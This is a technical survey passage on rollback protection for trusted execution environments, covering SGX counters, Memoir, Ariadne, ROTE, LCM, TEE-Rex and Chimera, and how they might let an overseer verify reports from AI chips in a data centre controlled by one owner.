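Each increment went through two enclaves, a background service, a driver and a small program in the management engine, and ended with a write to non-volatile storage. Most of the software in between was untrusted and could delay or drop messages but not forge them. The long path and the storage write made an increment far slower than a change to the enclave's own memory.

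The management engine stored one hash for all the counters, so an increment by any program caused another write there. A program that constantly incremented its counter would wear down storage that every other enclave on the machine also depended on, even though each enclave had its own counters.

### When all the counters disappeared

The database was outside protected memory, so an attacker could try to restore an old copy in which a counter still stood at 3. The old copy's hash would not match the one in the management engine, so the service enclave would treat the database as corrupt and start a new one, and every existing counter would be lost. The counters were also lost if the service enclave lost its pairing with the management engine, which could happen by accident.

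An enclave that found its counter missing could not tell whether an attack or an accident was responsible. Cen and Zhang told developers to detect the loss and handle it properly, but both ways of handling it have a drawback. If the enclave refuses to open its saved state, its user may lose the data because of an accidental fault. If it creates a new counter and carries on, attackers can deliberately corrupt the database and give the enclave whichever old file they choose, which is the rollback attack the counter was supposed to stop.

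A new counter had a different identifier from the old one, so the two could not be confused. An enclave was vulnerable if it treated a missing counter as a sign that it was running for the first time.

Remote users also had to trust more components. An enclave that relied on the counter service had to send them information about itself, the service enclave and the management engine. A flaw in the management engine's firmware could undermine an enclave even if the processor and the enclave's own code had none.

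### Intel's withdrawal of the counters

In a support article last reviewed in August 2021, Intel said it had removed the platform services from all Linux machines, including desktops and laptops, starting with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit. Forum posts give the version as 2.8, and the release notes from Intel (2026) support them by listing the service's header files and libraries among the items removed in 2.8. A developer who needed the counters on Linux would therefore have had to stay on 2.7.

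A developer who stays on an old version to keep the counters would have to give up some later security fixes, since the notes for versions 2.7.1 and 2.9 both list changes that address known vulnerabilities. The service also looks unlikely to return. Its enclave had to obtain a certificate using EPID, an older attestation method, before it could pair with the management engine, and Intel removed support for EPID attestation in version 2.28.

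In a forum thread started by Jangid__Mohit_Kumar, an Intel support representative explained the withdrawal. Almost no servers, and possibly none, contain the management engine that the counters needed. Servers were also the biggest market for SGX, so Intel decided to remove the service everywhere. Asked whether this was a market decision with no security concern behind it, the representative agreed. This was a support reply, not a formal statement by Intel's engineers, but it is consistent with the lack of counters on servers, where they were most needed.

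The same representative wrote that Intel no longer supported the service on any platform, but the 2021 support article lists the counter interface as still part of the Windows development kit and supported on Windows 10. The article is the more formal source, so the interface was probably still available on Windows at that point. Whether it still works on a given machine matters less each year, because Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025 and Intel has dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors since the 11th Core generation. AI data centres could not have used the service anyway, because they run on servers and mostly on Linux.

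### What Intel recommends instead

Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* is an article for developers who want to prevent rollback on Linux. It reports that some cloud providers get trusted time from a remote source and some use the TPM for counters. An enclave would reach either by calling functions in the untrusted part of its application. The only TPM commands the article names are for reading a clock, and it gives no procedure for counters.

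The Intel representative in the forum thread confirmed that SGX never had a secure path to any TPM, so developers who follow the suggestion have to verify the counter readings themselves. The enclave has to ask the TPM for a signed reading with a nonce, then check the signature and the counter's name.

The enclave must also know which TPM should have signed. Otherwise the operating system could forward the request to a genuine TPM in another machine, where the attacker has set up a counter with a convenient value. The enclave can store the right TPM's public key in its sealed state when it is first set up. The key doesn't change, so even an old copy of the sealed state will contain the right one. But if the enclave accepts the wrong TPM during setup, it will keep trusting that TPM.

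A rented virtual machine often has a virtual TPM, a program that the cloud provider runs. The provider also stores the TPM's counters, so it could roll them back unless it has anchored them in hardware. An overseer has the same problem if the chip's owner runs the virtual TPM.

The representative also suggested opening a secure connection from the enclave to a trusted time server. Quoting a GitHub discussion, the representative added that a counter could be treated as a kind of trusted time, so one mechanism could provide both. But a clock shows only how old a file is, not whether the enclave has sealed another since. A remote service would also have to store the latest version number, and the enclave's safety would then depend on whoever runs that service.

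### Designs that had assumed the counters

Briongos and colleagues listed 16 applications that rely on a counter to protect against rollback. Since the withdrawal, any of these that use Intel's service cannot be built as designed with a current Linux development kit, and they could never have run as designed on most servers. Proof of Luck blocks clones by reserving every counter on the machine, so a single shared counter elsewhere would not give it the same protection.

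A TPM is the closest substitute within the same machine, but switching to it can change a design's performance as well as its security. A program that raised an SGX counter at every save may hit the TPM's rate limits. If it uses a hybrid counter, a power cut may leave the counter thousands above the number in the latest genuine file, and an enclave that requires an exact match would then reject its own newest state.

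Developers who cannot accept these limits have looked outside the machine. Matetic and colleagues, for example, proposed that groups of enclaves keep counters for one another. If a chip reports to an overseer only once an hour, a counter in the same machine may still be fast and durable enough. The designer would have to check that the server has one, that the chip can authenticate it, and that the owner cannot delete it without the overseer noticing.

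## Tying saved state to a counter

A counter protects saved state only if each saved file contains the matching counter value. Every update therefore takes two steps, writing the file and raising the counter, and the power can fail between them. An attacker who owns the machine can cut the power at the most useful moment.

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch et al., 2011) splits state continuity into a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. Safety means that no attacker can force the program into a wrong or old state, and liveness means that a crash never leaves the program unable to continue. A design that ties files to a counter in the obvious way meets one requirement but not the other.

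### Raising first or saving first

Suppose a payment enclave has saved file 7, which contains a balance of 300, and the counter is also at 7. A new request arrives, and the enclave must save file 8 and raise the counter to 8.

If the enclave raises the counter first and the power fails before file 8 reaches the disk, the counter stands at 8 and the newest file is 7. A rollback attack would produce the same mismatch, so the enclave refuses to continue. Restarting doesn't help, because the counter cannot go down and no copy of file 8 exists, so an honest user permanently loses the data.

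A designer might relax the rule and let the enclave accept a file that is one step behind the counter. An attacker can then get the whole 300 paid out, delete file 8 and restart the enclave from file 7. The enclave handles this as an ordinary crash and pays the 300 again.

If the enclave saves first and the power fails before the counter increases, the counter is still at 7 and the disk holds files 7 and 8. File 7 matches the counter, so the enclave resumes from it and the user loses only the latest update. This works only if the enclave keeps file 7 until the counter has increased.

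Saving first avoids the lockout but lets two different files match the same counter value. The attacker asks the enclave to pay out 1, waits for it to write file 8 with a balance of 299, and cuts the power before the counter rises. After restarting the enclave from file 7, the attacker asks it to pay out 300. The enclave writes another file 8, with a balance of 0, raises the counter to 8 and pays. The attacker then restarts it from the earlier file 8, which also matches, and has 299 left to spend.

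The enclave must also hold back its reply until the counter has risen, or the attacker could read the reply and cut the power before the update is final. It also has to commit to a request before it starts work on it. Parno and colleagues considered a design in which the module does the work first, returns an encrypted result and reveals it only after the update is final. They rejected it partly because an attacker could measure how long the work took, or how large the encrypted result was, and abandon any request that seemed to have gone badly. If a wrong password takes longer to process than a right one, the attacker can guess without limit and never let a failure count.

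### Memoir: recording the requests themselves

Memoir raises first and still recovers from crashes. In place of a number, it stores a hash of every request the module has ever handled. The starting value *h*₀ is 0, and after the *n*th request *r*ₙ the value is

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ),

where ‖ means that the two inputs are joined end to end. The hash takes only 20 bytes of protected non-volatile memory, however long the history grows. In the basic version, a request runs as follows:

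1. Untrusted software writes the request *r*ₙ to disk, beside the latest saved state, and passes both to the module.
2. The module reads *h*ₙ₋₁ from protected memory and checks that the saved state carries the same value.
3. It computes *h*ₙ and writes it to protected memory.
4. It carries out the request and seals the new state together with *h*ₙ.
5. It returns the sealed state and the reply, and the untrusted software saves the state.

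If the power fails after step 3, protected memory holds *h*ₙ while the disk holds the old state, marked *h*ₙ₋₁, and the request *r*ₙ. The module hashes *h*ₙ₋₁ together with *r*ₙ. The result equals *h*ₙ, which proves that the module had already accepted this request, so it carries out the request again. If an attacker supplies a different request, the hash doesn't match *h*ₙ and the module refuses.

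Running a request twice is safe because the module is deterministic, so the same state and request always produce the same reply. An attacker who replays a password guess gets only the answer to that guess. Parno and colleagues handle the two usual sources of variation by including the time in the request and drawing random numbers from a seed in the saved state.

The basic version writes to protected memory once per request. On the desktop PC that Parno and colleagues tested, rollback protection added about 76 milliseconds to each request, of which 43 went to writing the request to disk and 33 to the protected write. The delay may be tolerable, but a busy module would soon wear out a TPM's memory.

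Their optimised version needs only two protected writes each time the machine starts. It keeps the running hash in a TPM register that software can change only by hashing in a new value. The register returns to zero when the machine restarts, so a checkpoint routine folds its contents into non-volatile memory before a shutdown. Parno and colleagues estimate that the memory would last more than 136 years at about one start a day.

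An attacker could cut the power to skip the checkpoint, so the module also sets a guard bit in non-volatile memory when it first changes the register after a start. The checkpoint clears the bit. If the bit is set and the register is at zero, the machine stopped without a checkpoint, and the module refuses to run. A secret value mixed into every register update stops the attacker from rebuilding an old hash in the register.

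With the optimisation, an accidental power failure also skips the checkpoint, so the machine needs an uninterruptible power supply that gives warning before it runs out. Parno and colleagues built both versions but not the hook that would trigger the checkpoint automatically in a crash, so they did not test that part of the recovery. Their machine-checked proofs cover the safety of both versions but not liveness.

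### Ariadne: one bit per update

Strackx and Piessens designed *Ariadne* (2016) to guarantee that a module either recovers from its last stored state or stops when it detects tampering. It works with an ordinary counter and changes only one bit of non-volatile memory per update, which they show is the minimum. A Gray code makes this possible by ordering binary patterns so that each differs from the next in one bit, whereas going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) in ordinary binary changes four.

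In Ariadne, the module seals its current state, the new request and the next counter value in a file, waits for the file to reach the disk, raises the counter, and only then carries out the request. If the power fails after the counter has risen, the module can complete the request after the restart because the file already contains it.

The danger in this order is a leftover file from an interrupted update, like the one with the balance of 299. Ariadne removes this danger by raising the counter twice during recovery. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, adopt the same rule and credit Strackx and Piessens with proving it necessary.

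In the payment example, the enclave restarts from file 7 while the attacker holds a leftover file 8. Raising the counter only to 8 would make the leftover valid, so the enclave can save its state as file 8, raise the counter to 8, save the state again as file 9 and raise the counter to 9 before it accepts any request. An enclave writes a file 9 only while the counter is at 8. During an uninterrupted recovery, the counter reaches 8 once and the enclave holds one state then, so only one file 9 can exist. If the attacker cuts the power during recovery, the enclave has not yet paid anything out, and it restarts recovery from the counter's current value.

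Each restart increments the counter twice, and an ordinary update increments it once. An owner who restarts the machine repeatedly can raise the counter by two each time without giving the enclave any work.

### Why two live copies get past the binding

The argument about file 9 assumes that only one copy of the enclave is running, but two copies started from the same current file both pass the check at startup. Memoir's basic module is less exposed to this problem, because it loads its state afresh and checks protected memory at every request. An SGX enclave usually stays in memory, and many designs check the counter only when they load a file.

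An enclave can catch some copies by checking the result of each increment. If two copies each save a file numbered 8 and then raise the counter, one receives 8 and the other 9. The copy that receives 9 can detect that something else has raised the counter and stop before it replies. But the counter is now ahead of both files, so neither copy can restart from them. The check also doesn't help with read-only requests, which don't raise the counter, so an outdated copy can keep answering them.

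The enclave therefore needs something outside itself to limit how many copies run. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) puts this limit in the security monitor, the trusted firmware that manages enclaves on RISC-V processors. With the paper's toolkit, Keyfort, the monitor does not start an enclave if the permitted number of copies, one by default, is already running. The monitor includes the limit in the attestation report, so a remote checker can see whether more than one copy can run at once.

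Keyfort's monitor also keeps a counter for each program that uses one. On a small RISC-V board, sealing the counter value with the state added 0.88% to 1.63% to the time to save or load 16 bytes, and less than 0.01% for a megabyte. But the monitor has to keep its own records in replay-protected storage, or an attacker could roll back both the monitor and the counters.

### Moving an enclave to another machine

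A limit on copies applies to one machine, but cloud operators routinely move programs between machines. The sealing key and the counter stay behind in the old hardware. Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* that earlier work on moving enclaves covered their working memory but overlooked sealed data and monotonic counters.

The new machine's counter will probably show a different value, and software cannot simply set it to match. If the old counter stood at 500 and the new one stands at 3, the enclave can seal an offset of 497 with its state and add it to every reading. The old machine is a harder problem because it still has a valid file and a matching counter. If someone restarts the enclave there, it will run on both machines with separate histories, each consistent with its own counter.

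*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) treats counters as part of the state an enclave must carry with it, along with its keys, sealed data and open files. In the paper's system, TALOS, the enclave encrypts this state before the move, and a trusted migration service on the destination starts the program there. The service checks the program's code and compares its system calls with the expected pattern before it trusts the restored enclave. It also keeps a one-to-one mapping between running programs and their identifiers, so an attacker cannot start extra copies. Vasileaidis and colleagues built prototypes for SGX and Keystone, an open RISC-V design.

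The mapping on the destination cannot disable the copy on the source machine, so the source has to shut its own copy down permanently. Memoir does this in a simple form for software upgrades. In a single protected update, the old module verifies the new one, moves into a final state in which it refuses every request, and encrypts its data for the new module. Rolling the old module back to an earlier state fails for the same reason as any other rollback.

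Keyfort's protocol for moving enclaves between machines must also handle lost messages. The source enclave exports its encrypted state and stops accepting input. The source's monitor pauses it, and the destination's monitor activates the new copy. The new copy loads the state but does not yet serve anyone. The destination then tells the source's monitor to destroy the old copy. Once the source confirms this, the new copy starts work and the destination sends a final acknowledgement.

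If that last message goes missing, the source has already destroyed its copy and cannot tell whether the new one is working, so it raises an alarm for a person to investigate. Wilde and colleagues considered keeping the old copy until the acknowledgement arrives, which would allow automatic recovery but could leave two copies active temporarily. They chose to risk having no copy, the same tradeoff as raising a counter before saving. For enclaves with up to 16 kilobytes of state, a successful move interrupted the service for less than 0.7 seconds.

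### Going back on purpose

Administrators sometimes have good reason to restore an old state, for example when a new software release crashes or has a security flaw. A strict counter scheme treats this as an attack. Switching off the protection for the repair would let an attacker restore an old state too.

REBOUND, a system by Burke and colleagues, restores an old version of a program by giving it a new, higher version number. Suppose version 7 is faulty and the administrator wants version 3 back. REBOUND seals the contents of version 3 as version 8, records that they came from version 3, and raises the counter to 8. The old file numbered 3 remains invalid, so an attacker who supplies it directly still fails.

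In REBOUND, a trusted component called the reference monitor carries out every change and keeps three append-only records: the versions of each file, the named restore points, and a log of who changed what and why. It hashes the three together and seals the result with the counter value. When an administrator is choosing a restore point, someone who controls the storage could present an outdated list with its original, genuine seal to steer the administrator towards a vulnerable release. REBOUND prevents this by checking the list against the latest seal, which an outdated list cannot match.

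To remove a version from use, the monitor likewise adds a permanent marker that bars any return to that version, so an auditor can later tell a deliberate removal from a missing record. Someone who hijacks an administrator's account can still order a harmful rollback, but the order stays in the log.

In tests with three software projects, REBOUND added less than a second to a rollback that took about 20 seconds in total. Its security argument is informal, unlike Memoir's machine-checked proofs. After a crash, the storage may hold saved states ahead of the counter, states behind it, several candidates or none. REBOUND leaves the choice to administrators and gives them records to base it on. Burke and colleagues leave the rules for choosing to future work.

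### What an honest crash leaves behind

If a design raises the counter before saving state, a power cut between the two steps leaves the counter at 8 and the newest saved state at 7. An attacker who deletes the saved state numbered 8 produces the same two numbers, so the numbers alone cannot distinguish an accident from an attempted rollback. Memoir can continue safely because it also holds the hash of the request that was in progress.

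A chip may raise its counter before it saves its state and sends the matching report. If the power fails between those steps, one counter value will have no report, even though nobody has hidden anything. If the chip recovers as Ariadne does, its counter will also go up by two at each restart, even if the chip has done no work in between. The overseer therefore needs to know the order of these steps and how much each restart adds to the counter.

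An enclave that requires an exact match stops at the first mismatch, so a crash cannot explain a larger difference. Someone may have lost or withheld several files, another program with access to the counter may have raised it, or a hybrid TPM counter may have jumped after a power cut.

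## Counters kept by groups of machines

Memoir and Ariadne write to non-volatile memory as rarely as they can, but they still need some in the machine and an authenticated path to it, and on many servers enclaves have neither. A group of machines can do without non-volatile memory. The enclaves on each machine keep the latest counter values of the other machines in working memory, which is fast and doesn't wear out. An enclave loses that memory when it stops, but the values survive as long as enough of the other machines keep running.

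### ROTE

Matetic and colleagues built their ROTE system on this idea. They assume an attacker who controls all the software outside the enclaves, decides when enclaves run and when machines reboot, and can intercept or drop anything on the network. The attacker may also have broken the SGX hardware protection on some of the machines.

Each machine runs a rollback enclave, a system service that keeps the counters of all the application enclaves on that machine. The rollback enclave also has its own counter, which increases whenever one of the local counters does, and the group stores this one number for each machine. Application enclaves communicate only with the local rollback enclave, so their developers don't have to deal with the rest of the group.

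Each machine must first learn which others belong to the group, and Matetic and colleagues list this enrolment among the main challenges of the design. Someone has to choose the machines, attest the rollback enclave on each, and give each the keys it needs to recognise the others. If the operating system could do this, it could set up a second group with fresh counters and connect an enclave to that group instead. A trusted person must therefore take part in enrolment at least once.

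Suppose the rollback enclave on machine T has its own counter at 7, and a payment enclave on T needs to save a new balance. The other machines in the group act as helpers.

1. The payment enclave asks T's rollback enclave for an increment. The rollback enclave raises the payment enclave's counter, then raises its own counter to 8.
2. It signs the 8 and sends it to the helpers.
3. Each helper records the 8 in its working memory and returns a message called an echo.
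4. When a quorum of helpers has replied, T's rollback enclave checks the echoes and sends each one back to the helper that produced it.
5. Each helper checks the returned echo and sends a final acknowledgement.
6. With a quorum of acknowledgements, T's rollback enclave seals its own table of counters and tells the payment enclave, which then accepts and seals its new state.

Steps 4 and 5 protect against a helper that restarts during an update. Suppose helper A records the 8, sends its echo and loses power before any other helper has received the 8. After restarting, A requests the current value from the others, which still return 7. If T relied on A's echo alone, it could count A towards its quorum although A no longer holds the 8. When the echo comes back, A no longer has a record of sending it, so A does not acknowledge it.

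ROTE raises the counter before the enclaves save their state, so a crash between the two steps can leave the helpers' count one ahead of the newest saved file. The same can happen with a counter kept in a single machine.

### The quorum in ROTE

Matetic and colleagues give the size of the group as

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1,

where *n* is the number of helpers, *f* is the number that the attacker may have compromised, and *u* is the number that may be unreachable at any one time. T cannot count on more than *n* − *u* answers, so the quorum is *f* + *u* + 1. Any two sets of helpers of that size have at least *f* + 1 members in common. At most *f* of these are compromised, so at least one uncompromised helper that confirmed the latest update will also answer when T restarts.

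T needs four helpers and a quorum of three to tolerate one compromised helper and one unreachable helper. In the example below, helper D misses the update from 7 to 8, helper A is offline when T restarts, and the attacker controls helper C.

| Helper | Value after the update | Answer when T restarts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | None |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C (compromised) | 8 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 7 |

The operating system gives T the old file, numbered 7. Two of the three answers are also 7, so a majority vote would accept the rollback. T's rollback enclave instead compares the file's number with the highest answer, 8, and refuses the file. If C answered 9, T would refuse its newest file too, which would stop the enclave but not roll it back. If the attacker also controlled B, all three answers could be 7 and the rollback would succeed.

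A group needs three helpers and a quorum of two to tolerate one unreachable machine and no compromised ones. To tolerate two of each, it needs seven helpers and a quorum of five.

### Restarts and speed in ROTE

After a restart, a rollback enclave sets up new encrypted sessions with the helpers and requests its counter. The helpers return its latest value and the values they hold for the other rollback enclaves, so the restarted enclave can resume helping them. It then opens the sealed table that the operating system supplies, compares the counter value inside with the highest value from the helpers, and continues if they match. An application enclave that restarts gets its counter from the local rollback enclave and checks its own file in the same way.

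Matetic and colleagues claim that an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting all participating platforms to their initial state, which they call all-or-nothing rollback. As long as a quorum keeps running, it holds the latest values. If every machine stops at once, the counters are lost from working memory, and no machine can confirm that another's sealed file is the latest. The attacker still cannot restore a chosen earlier state, such as one in which an account was full, because the group can only restart from its initial state.

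On a fast local network, the group added 1 to 2 milliseconds to each state update, compared with 80 to 250 milliseconds for an increment of Intel's SGX counter. In simulations of up to 20 machines on a local network, updates took about 3 milliseconds or less. Groups spread over long distances had delays of hundreds of milliseconds because each update needs two round trips. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) lists about 25 milliseconds for a write to a TPM counter and 20 for a write to a replay-protected block in flash storage.

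### LCM: clients that check the history

Enclaves that serve several clients can also keep their history with those clients. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) presents LCM, a protocol in which each client stores one hash and two sequence numbers, one for its own last operation and one for the last operation that a majority of clients have seen. LCM needs no helpers or counter hardware.

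The enclave numbers every operation and adds it to a running hash like Memoir's, known as a hash chain. For operation *o* with number *t* from client *i*, the new hash is

*h*ₜ = Hash(*h*ₜ₋₁ ‖ *o* ‖ *t* ‖ *i*).

The enclave returns *t* and *h*ₜ with its reply. The client stores both values and sends them back with its next request. The enclave keeps a table of the last number and hash it gave each client, and halts if the client's values don't match. This table is part of the sealed state, so a rollback also restores an old table.

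Suppose three clients, A, B and C, share an enclave and perform operations 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The server then restarts the enclave from the state saved after operation 2. If C sends the next request, it presents the number 3, which the restored table has no record of, so the enclave halts. If A sends the next request, it presents the number 1 and the matching hash, and the enclave accepts them. The enclave then numbers A's new operation 3 as well, and A receives a reply based on a state that lacks C's operation.

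To continue the deception, the server must permanently keep C away from that copy of the enclave, for example by giving C its own copy. Once two clients have seen different histories, the server can't connect them to the same copy without the enclave detecting it. This property is called fork-linearizability. Brandenburger and colleagues describe it as the strongest consistency possible against rollback when clients do not communicate with each other and the enclave has no trusted non-volatile memory.

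If A and C did communicate, they could find the fork at once, because they hold different hashes for operation 3.

LCM also lets each client see which of its operations are stable, meaning that a majority of clients have since received replies that take those operations into account. If the server isolates C on a separate copy, C's new operations never become stable, but C cannot tell this from a quiet period in which A and B have sent nothing. A and B are a majority of the three clients, so their operations continue to become stable and they see no sign of the fork. Clients can send empty requests at regular intervals so that a long delay is stronger evidence of a fork, and a client can hold back a critical action until an earlier operation is stable.

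An ordinary crash could look like an attack if the enclave saved its state but the client never received the reply. The client then resends its request and marks it as a retry. The enclave detects that it has already processed the request and resends the stored result.

LCM assumes that all clients are honest and trust one another. They share one communication key, so a dishonest client could send requests in another client's name. The protocol also cannot help a client whose messages the server drops.

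Brandenburger and colleagues tested LCM in 2017 on a Dell desktop with an Intel i7-6700 processor, using a small database in an SGX enclave. With requests in batches of up to 16, the database with LCM reached 72% to 98% of its throughput without rollback protection. LCM added 45 bytes to each request and 46 to each reply. A version that waited 60 milliseconds per operation, to imitate an SGX counter, handled about 12 operations a second. In these tests the database did not wait for the disk to confirm each write, so the figures leave out part of the slowdown from making data survive a crash.

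### Counters that the program does not wait for

In ROTE, the payment enclave waits for the group before it accepts each new state. ADAM-CS (advanced asynchronous monotonic counter service), introduced in 2021, instead lets the program continue while the increment is still under way.

Programs can avoid waiting for the counter if they accept a window in which rollback is still possible. In CRISP, the storage system by Hartono and colleagues, a program that saves data receives an expected counter value and continues immediately. A separate thread collects several saves, writes them to disk together and raises the counter once. Until the counter confirms that increment, an attacker can restore the state from before the batch. When a program needs to rule this out, it can call a function that returns only when the counter has reached the expected value. A payment enclave could call it before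 releasing money and skip it when saving a user's display settings.

Hartono and colleagues consider ROTE and ADAM-CS faster than the counters built into ordinary hardware but too complex for wide adoption. They used a USB device with a replay-protected memory block instead. *CVM-Store* (2026) describes a storage system for protected virtual machines, which have no monotonic counter of their own and must rely on an outside party. The system therefore leaves the choice of counter open. It groups saves into periods called epochs. In its safer mode, the program pauses further changes until the counter confirms the current epoch, so a crash loses at most one epoch. In its faster mode, a crash can lose two.

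### Nimble: endorsers beside cloud storage

Cloud providers already run storage that keeps several copies of data, so a counter service can rely on that storage for durability. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) does this to keep its trusted part small. The storage service holds a ledger, a list that applications can add entries to but not delete them from. Small programs called endorsers run beside it in trusted execution environments and keep a short summary of the ledger's latest entry.

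An application adds a hash of its new state to the ledger each time it saves. After a restart, it asks for the latest entry and compares it with the file it received. The storage could return an old ledger, but the endorsers would not sign that ledger's last entry as the latest. The latency was 30 milliseconds with Azure Table, a Microsoft storage service, which is much slower than ROTE on a local network but much faster than the SGX counter.

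### The restart-rollback model

Protocols that tolerate arbitrary misbehaviour, known as Byzantine faults, protect against rollback but need large groups and many messages. In *RR* (2023), Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues argued that these protocols use more machines and messages than necessary for trusted execution environments, because a machine running one always runs the right code and, besides crashing, can misbehave only by holding an old file after a restart.

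A machine can tell that it has restarted, because it has just run its start-up code. In the restart-rollback model, each replica (a machine with a copy of the shared data) marks its answers as suspicious after a restart. It removes the mark once it has checked its state against enough other replicas. The number of answers a reader needs grows with the number of suspicious ones. The smallest group has these sizes:

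*N* = max(*M*, *F*) + *F* + 1 replicas in total,

*W* = max(*M*, *F*) + 1 confirmations to write,

*R* = *F* + min(*s*, *M*) + 1 answers to read.

*M* is the largest number of replicas an attacker could roll back, *F* is the number that may be unreachable, and *s* is the number of suspicious answers.

With *M* = 4 and *F* = 2, the group has seven replicas and a write needs five. If none has restarted, a read needs only three answers, since at most two replicas missed the latest write. If three have restarted, all three may have held the latest write and gone back to an old state. Five of the seven may then be out of date, so a read needs six answers to include a current one.

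The administrator has to choose *M* in advance. Assuming that different administrators do not collude, Dinis and colleagues advise setting it to at least the largest number of replicas that any one administrator controls. In their example, one provider runs two data centres with two replicas each, and two other providers each run one data centre with three replicas. The first provider controls four replicas, so *M* is 4. One data centre failure can disable up to three replicas, so *F* is 3.

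Tests of the model used seven SGX servers with Intel Xeon E-2174G processors and network delays of about a millisecond. A simple shared store reached about 200,000 reads and 110,000 writes a second, the same as a protocol with no rollback protection. A Byzantine protocol reached about 30,000 reads and 2,000 writes a second. The tests used *M* = *F* = 2 and had no restarts, which are favourable conditions. Reads slow down when many replicas have recently restarted.

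### TEE-Rex: recovery from other machines' memory

A replica in the restart-rollback model still reads its own disk after a restart. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) presents TEE-Rex, an algorithm in which a restarted replica rebuilds its state from the other replicas, without durable storage or monotonic counters.

Keshavarzi and colleagues warn that it is unsafe for a recovering replica to ask a quorum and copy the newest state it finds. In the ROTE example, helper A confirmed a write, restarted before the others had received it, and copied the old value from them. The writer would still count A's confirmation, even though A had lost the write. Keshavarzi and colleagues also report finding serious safety errors in some earlier recovery designs.

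TEE-Rex puts no limit on how many replicas may be rolled back, provided that failures do not happen too often. It needs

*n* ≥ *d* + *c* + 1

replicas, where *d* is the number that fail for good or never stop crashing, and *c* is the number that crash at least once. If one replica may fail for good and three may crash at some point, five are enough. When failures are too frequent, the algorithm may stop making progress, but it still does not return old data.

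Without failures, a read or write takes four message delays, which is the best possible and matches protocols that tolerate only crashes. Keshavarzi and colleagues support TEE-Rex's design with proofs about the number of machines and messages it needs, but these do not show how fast it would be in a real system.

### Chimera: counters for a small part of the state

Chimera, a system by Liu and colleagues, protects different kinds of state differently. It is for groups of servers that agree on a shared log of transactions under an elected leader. Each server stores the log, which changes constantly, and a small record of the current epoch (here, one leader's term) and its own vote.

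Chimera protects each server's vote with a trusted counter, but not its log, because a restarted server can fetch missing log entries from the other servers. No other server has a reliable copy of the vote, so if an attacker rolled back that record, the server could vote twice in the same epoch and help elect two leaders. The counter rises only when the epoch changes, so ordinary transactions don't wait for it.

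Chimera also keeps a server from being locked out when a crash leaves its counter and saved record mismatched. It raises the epoch and the counter together, one step at a time. If they differ after a restart, the server takes the counter's value as the current epoch and does not vote in that epoch. The server loses one vote but can continue without knowing whether a crash or an attack caused the difference.

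The design needs 2*f* + 1 servers, of which an attacker may control at most *f*, and it does not cover cloning. The counter is a service run by a group of machines, so Chimera still needs a group counter, but less often.

Liu and colleagues tested Chimera in 2026 on up to 61 cloud machines with Intel TDX, each with four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A server with five gigabytes of log rejoined in 6.43 seconds, compared with 6.15 seconds without rollback protection and 117 seconds if it rejoined as a new member. In the smallest group on a local network, Chimera handled 68% more transactions than the unprotected version. The gain came from writing the log to disk in the background, which is safe because Chimera recovers the log from the group.

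### The designs compared

| Design | Who must be honest | Detected or prevented | Cost per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE (2017) | All but *f* helpers, and no reset of the whole group | Prevents rollback to a chosen old state | 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network |
| LCM (2017) | All clients | Detects a fork when a separated client returns | 91 bytes of extra traffic |
| ADAM-CS (2021) | Enough of the machines that run the counter | Prevents rollback of updates that the counter has confirmed | No wait for the counter |
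| Nimble (2023) | Enough of the endorsers | Detects old state at restart | 30 milliseconds with Azure Table |
| Restart-rollback model (2023) | Enough operators that at most *M* replicas roll back | Prevents old data from reaching readers | The same as crash-tolerant protocols |
| TEE-Rex (2025) | No fixed number, if failures are rare enough | Prevents old data from reaching readers | Four message delays |
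| Chimera (2026) | More than half of the servers | Prevents double votes and lost transactions | Counter update only when the epoch changes |

ROTE tolerates up to *f* helpers whose hardware protection the attacker has broken. LCM, the restart-rollback model, TEE-Rex and Chimera assume this protection holds on every machine.

### One owner for every chip

All of the designs in the table except LCM rely, at least to some extent, on the machines failing independently. This is a problem for a data centre full of AI chips, because one owner can switch off every chip in the building. Otherwise, such a data centre seems well suited to this approach, since its thousands of processors share a fast network and could keep one another's counters without any new non-volatile memory.

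If one administrator can roll back every replica, then in the restart-rollback model the number of replicas that can be rolled back, *M*, equals the total number, *N*. A write has to reach more than *M* replicas, which is impossible when the group has only *N*. For example, if the owner controls all seven replicas in a group, each write would need eight confirmations. Adding chips doesn't help, because the owner controls those as well.

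ROTE holds up better against compromised helpers. A group of 1,000 helpers that allows for 100 unreachable ones could tolerate up to 799 compromised ones, since 799 + 200 + 1 = 1,000. An owner who had to extract a key from 800 chips might give up. But the owner can cut the power to all 1,000 at once, which is the one case that Matetic and colleagues exclude. Cutting the power needs no skill and looks like an ordinary power failure.

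After such a restart, the group's counts are lost unless the overseer has its own record of them, and someone has to enrol the group again. If the owner can do this, it can reset the whole data centre's counters whenever it likes. If only the overseer can, the owner cannot hide the reset, but the overseer must either accept the owner's explanation or leave the whole data centre idle.

The remedy is to put some of the machines outside the owner's control. According to the formulas of Dinis and colleagues, a group that must keep working with two machines unreachable needs at least three outside machines, however many chips the owner contributes. Each write then reaches at least one machine the owner cannot roll back. The owner's chips add little to the security of such a group, so the outside machines might as well keep the counters alone.

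A regulator or the chip's manufacturer could run these machines, though the owner would then have to trust that party not to block its chips. The members of an international agreement could also share the task. If three governments each host three machines and every update needs six confirmations, no single government can roll back the counters, because it controls at most three of the six machines that confirmed the latest value. No single government can block updates either, because the other two host six machines.

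Two governments acting together could roll back all six machines that confirmed an update. Preventing this would require seven confirmations, but then any one government could stop all updates by disconnecting its three machines. A group of three governments therefore can't both stay safe when two collude and keep running when one leaves.

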